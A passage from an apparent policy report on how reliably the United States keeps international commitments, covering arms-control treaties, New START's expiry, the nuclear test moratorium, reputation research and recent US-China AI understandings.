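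The Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows that staying in a treaty is different from carrying it out. *The NPT Review Conference Must Address the Disarmament Deficit* (Arms Control Association, 2026), a statement by advocacy groups for this year's review conference, argues that none of the five nuclear powers in the treaty can credibly claim to be negotiating disarmament in good faith. A rival looking only at membership would count 56 years of American reliability, but a country without nuclear weapons that cared mainly about disarmament would consider the United States less reliable.

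The Chemical Weapons Convention required much more of the United States, which had to destroy nearly 28,000 tonnes of chemical agents under international inspection. George H. W. Bush signed the convention in January 1993, and a Republican-controlled Senate approved it in 1997, when Clinton was president. The United States missed its extended 2012 deadline by 11 years, but it continued the work through four changes of the president's party and finished in July 2023. A president who left the convention now would not get the old weapons back, so this commitment is better protected than one that depends on each president's restraint.

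### New START

New START's history is more complicated than that of any agreement the United States left. President Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed the treaty in April 2010. The Senate approved it 71 to 26, with most Republicans opposed, and it entered into force on 5 February 2011. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each country could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, and the two exchanged data on their forces. The treaty would last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five years.

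Trump disliked New START but stayed in it throughout his first term, although its supreme-interests clause would have let him leave on three months' notice. His administration held out for a broader agreement that would cover more kinds of Russian warheads and eventually include China. In October 2020 Russia offered to extend the treaty for a year and freeze its total number of warheads, but the two governments couldn't agree on how to verify a freeze.

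When Biden took office, New START had 16 days left. He and Putin extended it for the full five years, two days before it would have expired. Biden didn't need a new Senate vote because the treaty the Senate had approved allowed an extension. The change of party helped the agreement survive. A reelected Trump might have accepted a shorter extension, but he had shown little interest in a five-year one.

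Inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that Russia was suspending the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. He said Russia would still observe the limits on warheads, missiles and bombers. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and stopped sharing its data in response, but it did not withdraw. The treaty's limits lasted another three years, though they were harder to check without inspections.

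In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. Trump could have accepted this as a political commitment without asking the Senate. He said at first that it sounded like a good idea, but the United States made no formal commitment. According to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), the administration wanted a "better" agreement that included China. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two countries without any legally binding limits on their nuclear forces, as Woolf (2026) notes in *Nuclear Norms in an Era of Renewed Nuclear Competition*.

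The United States never withdrew from New START, and the treaty lasted the full 15 years that its text allowed, so a base rate of withdrawals would count it as a promise kept. Russia blocked the inspections. But a rival that wanted lasting limits on American weapons no longer has them, and Trump passed up a simple chance to continue them informally. When an agreement has a fixed term, a president who opposes it can let it expire instead of withdrawing.

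Little has replaced New START. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months while they discussed a successor. When the six months were up, a source told Kommersant that no dialogue was under way. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said in late September that talks should have started "yesterday."

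The United States was also pressing China that autumn for reciprocal visits to nuclear sites, as Atwood and Winkie (2026) report in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits*. On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and did not commit to reducing their arsenals, according to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026) in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*.

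### The moratorium on nuclear tests

The United States has not conducted a nuclear test explosion since September 1992, even though no treaty in force forbids low-yield underground tests. In October 1992 George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that halted tests for nine months. Bill Clinton extended the halt and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected in 1999. The 1992 law also banned American tests after September 1996 until another country tested, so the ban ended when India tested in 1998.

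Since then, the moratorium has rested mostly on policy. The United States gave it some international standing in 2000, when it joined other members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in endorsing a halt to tests until the test ban enters into force. That was a political commitment, like the Iran deal. Yet the moratorium has survived six changes of party in the White House, twice as many as the INF Treaty did before Trump left it.

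American interests explain the halt in US nuclear testing better than the commitment's legal form does. The United States carried out more than half of the world's 2,000-plus nuclear explosions, so it already had more test data than any other country. It can check its warheads with computer simulations and experiments that produce no nuclear chain reaction. If everyone resumed testing, countries with less experience would probably learn more than the United States.

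The moratorium is now under more strain than at any time since it began. In October 2025 Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) discusses the confusion that followed. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and it was unclear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Later statements by the vice president and the defense secretary didn't clarify which he meant.

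In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear explosion at its Lop Nur test site in June 2020. International monitoring data on the event are inconclusive, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). Distant sensors may be unable to tell a tiny nuclear blast from a chemical one or a small earthquake. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would allow inspectors to visit the site, but it cannot enter into force until nine more states, including the United States, ratify it.

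On 30 September 2026 the United States set off an underground blast in Nevada. The National Nuclear Security Administration (2026) said the blast used chemical explosives and was meant to improve the detection of small nuclear tests. The moratorium on nuclear testing therefore still held as of October 2026, but it depended on a president who had publicly threatened to end it.

### Commitments that the other party opposed

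The narrowest comparison is with major commitments that most politicians in the other party opposed at the outset. We should judge opposition by what people said at that time, because if we call an agreement contested only after a president has left it, contested agreements will fail by definition.

Even by this test, several survived the arrival of a hostile president:

- Ronald Reagan campaigned against giving up the Panama Canal, and most Republican senators voted against the Canal treaties in 1978. As president he kept them, and the United States handed over the canal on schedule at the end of 1999.
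- Reagan also called SALT II fatally flawed. The Senate never approved it, but he observed its main limits until late 1986, partly because the Soviet Union was in a position to add weapons faster.
- Trump stayed in New START throughout his first term, as most Republicans' votes against it in 2010 might not have led one to expect.

The United States left the Iran deal, and twice left the Paris Agreement, under the next president from the other party. The Agreed Framework of 1994, in which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel and promised reactors, also ended that way. It collapsed after George W. Bush's administration accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly working on uranium enrichment, so North Korea shares the blame.

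Four of these commitments failed and three survived. The list includes only prominent cases, and adding two or three more could change the proportion considerably. But the failure rate is clearly far higher than for ordinary treaties. If one American party opposes a promise, a foreign government would be unwise to judge its chances by the thousands of agreements that nobody in Washington disputes.

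### An illustration: surviving three elections

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast. The presidency changed party in six of the nine elections from 1992 to 2024, or about 0.67 of them. Let q be the probability that a change of party ends a particular commitment. The chance that an election leads to the commitment's end is then 0.67q, and the chance that the commitment survives three elections is:

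(1 − 0.67q)³

| q | Chance of surviving three elections | Chance of surviving five elections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

If each change of party had a 0.05 chance of ending a commitment (q = 0.05), the commitment would very probably survive three elections. With a q of 0.5, it would probably end before then. The frequency of party changes matters less. All three elections from 2016 to 2024 changed the party in power, and if every election did so, the chance of surviving three elections would be 0.86 for a q of 0.05 and 0.13 for a q of 0.5.

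The value of q depends on how strongly the incoming party opposes the commitment, what the United States would lose by leaving, whether the other side is complying, and how easily a president can leave. Trump had to renew sanctions waivers every few months to stay in the Iran deal, whereas leaving New START would have required formal notice. The likely value of q for an AI agreement depends on the same factors.

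The risk also depends on which party takes over. Three of the six changes of party brought in a Republican. If a Republican takeover had a 0.5 chance of ending an agreement and a Democratic takeover had no chance, the average q would be 0.25, and the agreement would have a 0.58 chance of surviving three elections. But if a Democrat had just made the agreement, the first change of party would bring in a Republican, so the average would understate the early risk.

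The formula also applies the same q to every commitment at every election, which is unrealistic. If half of a group of agreements had a q of 0.05 and half had a q of 0.5, about 60 percent would remain after three elections, and three quarters of those would have the lower q. A surviving agreement would then have, on average, about a 75 percent chance of lasting three more elections. An agreement's age is therefore some evidence that it will last, although the United States withdrew from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties after many years.

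Finally, the model covers only exits that follow a change of party. It omits cases in which a president abandons his own agreement, as Trump did with the Iran memorandum of June 2026, or the United States later rejoins one, as it did with the Paris Agreement under Biden. It also omits Russia's refusal, which ended inspections under New START, and the treaty's expiration date, which ended its limits.

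## What rivals infer from an exit

A rival that calculated how often the United States keeps its promises would make a different forecast from one that remembered only the famous exits, but it is not clear that governments do either. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how far leaders judge other states by their past conduct. Much of their evidence concerns threats to fight, so it bears only indirectly on the third premise, which is about promises to cooperate.

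### What a reputation attaches to

A reputation is what others believe about an actor because of its past conduct. To forecast American conduct from the Iran exit, an observer must first decide who or what was responsible for it. There are at least five possible answers, and each leads to a different forecast.

| Reputation attaches to | Lesson of the 2018 exit | American promise that would look safer |
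|---|---|---|
| The state | The United States leaves agreements | None |
| The president | Trump leaves agreements | One that Trump will not be in office to end |
| The party | Republicans leave agreements that Democrats made | One that Republicans made or supported |
| The legal form | Presidents drop promises that the Senate never approved | An Article II treaty |
| The issue | The United States will not accept a limited deal with Iran | One with another country or on another subject |

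In 2018, Ethics & International Affairs warned North Korea to distrust any bargain made outside the treaty process. That warning follows from the fourth reading. Iran's later demand for a guarantee against withdrawal by the next president fits the first or third reading. If Iran had blamed only Trump, it would have worried less about an agreement with Biden, at least until Trump seemed likely to return.

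In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) argued that reputation has weaker and more complicated effects than most scholars had assumed. They held that a state has several reputations, so its record on trade may be a poor guide to its record on arms. In *Unpacking the State's Reputation*, Brewster (2009) asked how well one government's violations predict what a different government of the same state will do. This question is especially awkward for the United States because the presidency has changed parties so often.

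*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) tested whether people blame the leader or the country. Its two survey experiments found large reputational effects for countries and moderate ones for leaders. The leader's own record counted for more when the leader had more influence over the decision. The experiments concerned willingness to fight, but the same reasoning applies to treaties. Because an American president can usually withdraw from an agreement without Congress, observers have some reason to blame the president rather than the country. If Congress had to approve withdrawals, there would probably be fewer of them, but each would reflect worse on the country.

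### The dispute over threats

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear strategy, argued in 1966 that if a state failed to respond to a challenge in one place, it would face bolder challenges elsewhere. Jonathan Mercer and Daryl Press later looked for evidence that leaders reason this way and found little.

Mercer's *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) draws on psychology to argue that people tend to attribute conduct they welcome to circumstances and conduct they dislike to the other person's character. Leaders welcome an adversary's retreat, so they attribute it to the situation and do not conclude that the adversary is weak. Press's *Calculating Credibility* (2005) examines European crises of the 1930s and the Cold War and finds that neither Nazi leaders nor American officials predicted their opponents' behavior from a record of backing down. They looked instead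 at the balance of power and at what each side had at stake.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo replied in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015) that such studies examine the wrong period. By the time a crisis begins, leaders have already used the past to judge what an opponent cares about, and they spend the crisis discussing new information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister reasoned that Britain had preferred to bargain over its colonies ever since the Suez crisis of 1956. A historian who read only the records from after the invasion would miss this reasoning.

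They then tested the idea on 2,332 militarized disputes between 1816 and 2001. After controlling for how many disputes each country had been in, they found that a country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. When they excluded challenges from the state to which the country had yielded, the increase fell from over 100 percent to about 60 percent, so other states also learned from the country's yielding, but less than the state that had won the concession.

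A country that had yielded over territory was more than 15 times as likely to face another territorial challenge, while yielding over other issues had no statistically significant effect on that risk. A change of leader made no detectable difference, which counts against the view that reputations belong mainly to presidents.

A skeptic replied to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo in the online magazine War on the Rocks, accepting that a state's record probably influences its adversaries. But the skeptic argued that this doesn't mean the United States must intervene in one country to threaten another effectively.

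Mercer and Press would probably disagree about treaty exits. On Mercer's theory, a government that wanted an agreement to last should blame the other side's character for the exit, because it dislikes the outcome. Iran would then have become more distrustful when Trump left the nuclear deal in 2018. Russia would have learned less from the INF exit if, as some American officials believed, it wanted the treaty to end. Press's approach suggests that a rival would ignore the exit and ask what the next president stood to gain by keeping a promise. But an exit is evidence of how much a president values an agreement. Trump showed how little he valued the Iran deal's limits by leaving it, and a rival that took this into account would still be using past conduct.

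### Promises to lenders and allies

Promises to repay debt have left a longer record than promises to limit weapons. Michael Tomz, in *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), studied lending to governments over three centuries and concluded that investors change their minds about a borrower when it acts differently than they expected. A government that keeps paying through a depression improves its reputation more than one that pays in a boom.

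Finance & Development (2015), the International Monetary Fund's magazine, reported that governments that defaulted between 1970 and 2011 paid about 4 percentage points of extra interest after renegotiating their debts, and that this premium fell to about 2 points within five years. A poor credit history accounted for roughly 60 percent of the gap between their interest rates and the benchmark, and weak economies accounted for the rest.

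Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, writing in War on the Rocks, cite similar evidence from research on alliances showing that countries that honor them attract more partners and get better terms than countries that don't. So the evidence that past conduct matters is, if anything, more directly relevant to promises than to threats. A rival that doubted American promises might still sign an agreement but ask for more at the start, much as lenders usually charge a defaulter more rather than refuse to lend.

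Tomz's point about expectations helps explain why the same exit can change some opinions and not others. In a University of Maryland poll taken before the Iran exit, seven in ten Iranians thought Trump might decide not to abide by the deal. Malcolm Turnbull, then Australia's prime minister, said he regretted the decision but noted that Trump had long promised it.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the reasoning precise. Suppose a rival thinks the probability is p that the United States is an opportunist, which leaves agreements whenever it sees an advantage. Let a be the chance that an opportunist would have left in the circumstances, and b the chance that a faithful partner would have. After an exit, the rival should believe that the United States is an opportunist with probability:

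pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The values below are invented for illustration.

| Case | p before | a | b | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival kept the agreement | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Rival broke the agreement | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Rival kept it but already distrusted the United States | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.99 |

The first case resembles Iran's position in 2018, and the second resembles Russia's under the INF Treaty. A faithful partner might well leave a treaty after the other side seriously violated it, so the INF exit should have changed Russia's opinion of the United States less than the 2018 exit changed Iran's. In the third case, the rival already has little trust in the United States, and its behavior might not change at all.

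A government that cannot verify an alleged violation cannot easily tell a justified exit from a pretext. Russia knew how far its 9M729 missile could fly, but most other governments had to rely on American accusations whose evidence was secret. Nelson (2026) argues in *Phantom Signaling* that the United States has damaged its nuclear credibility by making such accusations without evidence that others can check. Nelson also claims that allies increasingly doubt American promises, though this is an analyst's judgment.

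### What governments do after an exit

*Damaged Relations* (Schmidt 2023) tests whether leaving a treaty reduces later cooperation. It covers 222 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, counting only the first exits from a treaty because one departure can prompt others. It measures a government's cooperation with the leaving state by counting how many of that state's existing treaties the government joins each year.

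Schmidt compared the leaving state's former treaty partners with similar governments outside the treaty. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among outsiders from the change among partners:

effect = (partners after − partners before) − (outsiders after − outsiders before)

If the average partner went from joining 1.5 such treaties to joining 0.5, while the average outsider went from 1 to 0.5, the effect would be −1 − (−0.5) = −0.5. Subtracting the outsiders' change removes any general decline in treaty-making from the estimate.

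In the seven years after a state left a treaty, its former partners joined 7.9 percent fewer treaties with it than they otherwise would have. Schmidt calculates that for a typical treaty with 25 members, this means 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368. States outside the treaty also knew about the exit but did not change their behavior. The decline did not start before the exit, which is some evidence that the exit caused it, rather than worsening relations causing both.

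Schmidt argues that governments learn mainly from promises made to them. This is a problem for the simplest version of the third premise, in which every rival reads the American record and trusts the United States less. After the United States left the Iran deal, the other parties expressed disappointment at a broken commitment, while Japan, which was not a party, said only that it would be discouraging if the deal could not continue. If Schmidt is right, Iran and the European governments would have learned much more from the 2018 exit than China would learn from the INF exit.

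Three further findings matter for the American cases. Exits by major powers had larger effects than exits by other states. Leaving an economic or security treaty reduced cooperation on other subjects, while leaving an environmental or human rights treaty had less effect outside its own field. The effect was about the same whether or not the leaving state changed leaders.

France's partial withdrawal from NATO in 1966 shows how the damage can occur. President Johnson told American officials to avoid reprisals, but senior Americans and West Germans still sought tougher terms from France in later negotiations. The Soviet Union saw an opportunity, and its ambassador said Moscow would be happy to sign an alliance or a nonaggression treaty with France.

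The 7.9 percent effect is modest, and the American exits differ from most of those Schmidt studied. Only 9 of the 222 were from security treaties. The data exclude two-country treaties such as the ABM and INF treaties, and they end before Trump took office. They also count every ratification equally, so a government could join almost as many treaties with the United States as before and still refuse the most important one.

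Leaving treaties often is not by itself a sign of bad faith. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, which counted more than 4,800 withdrawals recorded between 1919 and 2019, found that some of the most frequent leavers, such as Canada, Sweden and the Netherlands, are among the states most invested in cooperation.

Agreements usually survive when a member leaves. In a study of 532 international organizations, von Borzyskowski found that withdrawals in general did not shorten an organization's life, though the exit of a founding member could. Organizations were more likely to survive when the departing state was economically powerful, often because they reformed or the state came back. Schmidt later found that leaving a treaty speeds up reform of that treaty but hinders reform of others, because it damages relations between the departing state and the remaining members.

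### What foreign publics think

Surveys can measure reactions to an exit more directly than treaty counts. Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate describe an experiment in Argentina in Good Authority's *When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (2026). Some respondents read that the United States had left the Paris Agreement, others that Argentina might leave, and the rest only background information. News of the American exit slightly reduced concern about the climate but did not meaningfully change support for the Paris Agreement or international law. News that Argentina might leave reduced support for the agreement.

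The experiment suggests that an American exit does little to discredit an agreement in the eyes of people in other countries. It did not test whether they would trust a new American promise.

*Trump Gets Negative Reviews Internationally* (Wike, Silver and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 42,151 adults in 36 countries, conducted between February and May 2026. In a typical country, 47 percent called the United States a reliable partner and 50 percent called it unreliable, according to Axios' *Trump's America gets global side-eye* (2026). The table shows the percentage in six countries who said the United States was a somewhat or very reliable partner.

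| Country | 2021 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 68 | 83 | 35 |
| Germany | 72 | 83 | 39 |
| Sweden | 62 | 83 | 31 |
| South Korea | 58 | 83 | 57 |
| Japan | 76 | 76 | 59 |
| Greece | 56 | 52 | 48 |

The United States had made five of the six exits by 2022, but 83 percent of Canadians, Germans and Swedes still called it a reliable partner that year. If the public held exits against the country, those figures should have been lower. The recovery under Biden and the fall under Trump fit the view that people judge the president. But the question was about partnership in general, and answers in 2026 may also have been influenced by tariffs, Greenland and the war with Iran. Wike and colleagues found signs that opinion in some countries worsened as the war went on. In Israel, which fought alongside the United States, the share calling it reliable rose from 83 to 87 percent.

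These figures are weak evidence about rival governments. Pew did not survey Russia, China, Iran or North Korea, and ministries have intelligence reports and negotiating records that the public never sees. Governments also have to deal with the United States whatever they think of it. The South Korean government, for example, cannot easily replace its American ally even though its voters have lost confidence in Washington. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo and, separately, Schmidt found that a change of leader did not erase the effect of past conduct on governments, whereas public opinion seems to recover quickly.

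### What officials said after the 2018 exit

The day after Trump withdrew from the Iran deal, Martin Malin of Harvard's Belfer Center wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018) that no country, "friend or foe," could go on taking American assurances at face value. He found it hard to imagine how the administration would negotiate trade agreements or the denuclearization of North Korea.

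The forecast about trade was wrong. South Korea signed a revised trade agreement in September 2018, Mexico and Canada signed one that November, and Japan and China signed agreements within two years. Malin was right that North Korea would not disarm, but the Iran exit may have had little to do with it.

North Korea's first moves after the United States left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018 showed no sign of alarm. The next day, it released three American prisoners to Secretary of State Pompeo in Pyongyang. A week later Kim Kye Gwan, its first vice foreign minister, threatened to call off the planned summit with Trump. He objected mainly to John Bolton's proposal to use Libya's disarmament as a model. Libya had given up its nuclear program in 2003, and NATO-backed rebels overthrew its leader in 2011. North Korea blew up tunnels at its nuclear test site on 24 May, and Kim Jong Un met Trump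 in Singapore on 12 June.

North Korean officials did speak of distrust later in the year. During a visit to Tehran in August, Foreign Minister Ri Yong Ho reportedly told the speaker of Iran's parliament that North Korea would keep its nuclear know-how because American hostility would not end, a remark that suited his hosts. In September he told the United Nations that North Korea would not disarm first without trust in the United States, a statement that supported his bargaining position.

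That position was also much older than the Iran exit. In 2005 North Korea and five other governments agreed to proceed on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action." In July 2015, a week after Iran made its deal, North Korea's foreign ministry said it had no interest in talks about freezing or dismantling its weapons first. At the Hanoi summit in February 2019, North Korea still offered to dismantle its main nuclear complex only in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. The exit may have confirmed what North Korea already believed, as in the third case of the Bayes table, but there is little sign that it changed its terms.

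In May 2018, Russia's foreign ministry called the US exit from the Iran nuclear deal new proof that Washington could not be counted on to keep agreements. Later that month, Putin complained that nobody could plan ahead if agreements came up for revision every four years. That complaint treats American elections as the problem, but in December 2021 he blamed the country as a whole, telling his generals that even legal guarantees from the United States could not be trusted because it easily left treaties that no longer interested it.

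Four days before Putin said this, his government had published two draft treaties that asked the United States and NATO for guarantees of this kind. He invaded Ukraine two months later, so both the drafts and the complaint may have been meant mainly to justify the war. But in early 2021 he had extended New START for five years, and in 2025 he proposed keeping its limits for another year without a treaty. Those decisions are better evidence than his speeches, and they show at least that he thought some American commitments were worth having.

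China's foreign ministry said it regretted the Iran exit and urged everyone to keep to the deal. China complained more sharply about promises the United States had made to China itself. In a 2019 white paper on their trade dispute, the Chinese government accused the United States of going back on its word three times. In one case, in May 2018, the White House revived its tariff plans ten days after the two governments issued a joint statement to calm the dispute. This fits Schmidt's finding that governments react most to promises made to them.

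Chinese officials gave a different reason for refusing to join nuclear arms talks. Fu Cong, the foreign ministry's arms control chief, said in July 2020 that China would be happy to take part if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level. Press would expect an answer like this, based on the balance of forces rather than on whether Americans keep their word. But a diplomat's public reasons may differ from the private ones.

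### Whether rivals changed their terms

Rivals kept making agreements with the United States after its exits, which suggests that the exits did not make them unwilling to deal. Russia signed the Moscow Treaty in May 2002, before the ABM withdrawal had taken effect, and New START in 2010. Iran signed the memorandum of June 2026, eight years after the United States left the nuclear deal. In November 2026, Xi Jinping joined Trump and Putin in promising a dialogue on nuclear risks.

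A government that distrusts the other side may still sign an agreement because it gets most of the benefit early, can leave easily, or faces a worse alternative. Counting signed agreements also misses those that distrust prevented. The terms rivals accepted, and what they asked for in return, are better evidence of trust.

In 2002 Putin asked for the Moscow Treaty to be legally binding, even though the United States had just shown that it could leave a binding treaty. This suggests that Russia still saw some value in binding treaties, though it needed little protection while its own forces were shrinking.

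The effect of the ABM exit is easier to see in New START. Russia wanted to restrict missile defenses again, and the United States would not agree. The preamble acknowledged a connection between offensive and defensive weapons, and the treaty banned converting launchers for offensive missiles to hold defensive interceptors. Russia also stated that a buildup of US missile defenses that threatened its forces would justify withdrawal, in effect making the lost ABM limits a condition for staying in the new treaty. The United States replied that the statement did not bind it and went on to build a missile defense site in Romania. Russia did not withdraw in response, which suggests that the condition was partly for show.

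China's recent bargains have been easy to reverse. The trade agreement of January 2020 let either government withdraw if it thought the other had penalized it in bad faith. In October 2025 China suspended for one year its new controls on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, and the United States suspended measures of its own for the same period. If the United States broke its side, China could quickly restore its controls. Such terms protect a government that doubts its partner, but the United States also doubted China and wanted ways to retaliate, so American exits alone can't explain them. The November 2026 declaration provides very little evidence, since China gave up no weapons under it.

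Iran changed its terms most clearly. Under the 2015 deal, it shipped out most of its enriched uranium and disabled a reactor before most sanctions relief began. In 2026, it wanted some relief before it would start talks on a final deal. Iran had kept its side of an agreement and then lost most of the benefits, so both Schmidt's theory and Tomz's would predict the largest reaction from Iran. The United States had also attacked Iran twice during negotiations by 2026, so the exit may not explain the whole change. But Iran first demanded a guarantee before either attack, so at least that demand was probably a response to the exit.

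## American AI commitments so far

If governments learn mainly from promises made to them, as Schmidt found, China will judge a future American promise on AI partly by the few it has already received. Almost all American promises to other governments about AI have been political commitments. The exception is a convention that the United States signed but never ratified. Foreign governments and companies have also relied on American domestic policy, which a president can change without breaking a promise.

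In the table, "untested" means that the United States has not visibly had to choose between keeping a promise and gaining something by breaking it.

| Commitment | Date | Form | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration on military AI | February 2023, revised November 2023 | Political commitment | Not publicly renounced; outsiders can't check it |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Political commitment | Partly kept |
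| Council of Europe convention on AI | Signed 5 September 2024 | Treaty, not ratified | Never binding on the United States |
| Statement with China on nuclear weapons | 16 November 2024 | Political commitment | Untested |
| AI dialogue and incident channel with China | 26 September 2026 | Political commitment | Announced; too early to judge |
| Understanding with China on military decisions | Announced 20 November 2026 | Spoken understanding, no published text | Not in China's account; too early to judge |
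| Biden's executive order on AI | 30 October 2023 | Domestic policy | Dropped 20 January 2025, later replaced in part |
| Rule on exports of AI chips | 15 January 2025 | Domestic policy | Dropped May 2025; other limits on China remain |

### Promises to groups of countries

The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at a 2023 summit on AI safety in Britain. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, and resolved to work together to identify the risks and to keep meeting. The Biden administration set up an institute to test advanced models, and in November 2024 the United States helped launch an international network of such institutes, which did not initially include China.

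The Trump administration kept the American institute but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, reports that the institutes' wider work has narrowed to subjects such as cybersecurity and alignment (getting AI systems to do what their makers intend). This work still counts as cooperation on AI risk, but the declaration set no targets or deadlines, so it would be hard for a government to violate.

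In February 2025 the United States refused to sign the closing statement of the next major summit, in Paris, which China and about 60 other governments and organizations endorsed. Vice President JD Vance told the meeting that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. The United States had promised nothing in Paris, so its refusal was not a withdrawal. Britain's Labour government also refused, complaining that the text was vague about global governance and contained too little on national security, so the position was not purely a Republican one. Still, the American refusal showed other governments, within a month of Trump's return, that he would not simply continue the work begun at Bletchley.

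The State Department introduced the declaration on military AI in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than 50 countries endorsed it, though China and Russia did not. The endorsing countries pledged to test military AI systems thoroughly, to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, and to be able to shut down a system that behaved unexpectedly. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised one left this out. Trump has apparently never renounced the declaration. In February 2026, however, neither the United States nor China joined the 35 countries that endorsed a new statement on military AI at a conference in Spain.

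The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty that requires members to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights and democracy. The Biden administration signed it in September 2024 but left office without ratifying it. The United States also signed but never ratified the nuclear test ban treaty, so it never became a party to either.

### Policies that others relied on

An executive order is a president's instruction to the government's own officials and, unlike an executive agreement, is not a commitment to another country. Biden signed his order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit, so foreign governments could reasonably see it as the American plan for acting on the concerns they were about to discuss. It required companies training the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal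 the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

His administration later issued a new order, which *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes as setting up a framework for companies to work with the government on the risks of their models. By September 2026 the United States also had a voluntary scheme for testing advanced models before release, which restored some government involvement in testing but not Biden's reporting requirement.

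The chip rule was even shorter-lived. The Commerce Department published it five days before Biden left office. It let 18 allies and partners buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions, capped sales to most other countries, and kept China and Russia barred from buying them. A capped country could raise its limit by reaching a security agreement with the United States. Companies were due to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the department said it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

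Few foreign governments had reason to feel betrayed, since many of those facing caps had objected to the rule. The restrictions on China outlasted the rule. The Commerce Department tightened them again in the week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, including for chips in overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

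American policy can also change much more often than once per presidency. On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its powerful Mythos model with added safeguards. Three days later the government restricted foreign access to both, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. By mid-July, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, the government had lifted the controls on Fable but still limited Mythos to approved American users. A foreign company that had built a product on Fable in those three days would have had no promise of continued access.

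These reversals don't belong on the list of broken international agreements, but a rival still has reason to consider them, because the United States would need domestic rules to carry out most promises about AI companies. When Trump revoked Biden's order, American developers no longer had to report their tests, even though the Bletchley Declaration was unchanged. As with the Paris Agreement, a president can remain in an international commitment while abandoning the policy that carried it out.

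### What Washington and Beijing each announced

The United States and China have announced three AI understandings, with less agreement between their accounts each time.

| Understanding | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Both leaders affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same in substance |
| September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," meeting next "by November 2026," and a channel for "SI incidents" | An "AI Dialogue," meeting next "in November 2026," and a channel for "AI incidents" |
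| November 2026 | Humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI | Xi said AI should always remain under human control; no agreement on military decisions reported |

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first formal talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

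Six months later, on 16 November, Biden met Xi in Lima. The White House announced that both had affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," and China's account of the meeting included the same point. Without that control, a system might launch weapons in response to a false warning before anyone had time to question it.

The two leaders issued parallel statements, and there was no treaty text for them to sign. Werbach writes that they signed an agreement committing both countries to let only a human launch a nuclear strike. MacCarthy and Schonander more accurately say that it was not a formal agreement and that neither side made its policy conditional on the other's.

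The United States had already adopted the policy. Its 2022 nuclear review said a human would remain "in the loop" for decisions about using nuclear weapons, and Britain and France had made similar pledges, so the new commitment in Lima was China's. In December 2024 Congress added some domestic support through the annual defense act, which declared that AI should not compromise the principle that humans must act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A later Congress could repeal this statement of policy, but a president could not revoke it with an executive order.

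The nuclear statement has survived a change of party in the White House, at least in the sense that Trump has not disowned it. This is weak evidence of reliability, because American commanders have their own reasons for not handing nuclear decisions to a machine, and no inspector checks whether either country has done so.

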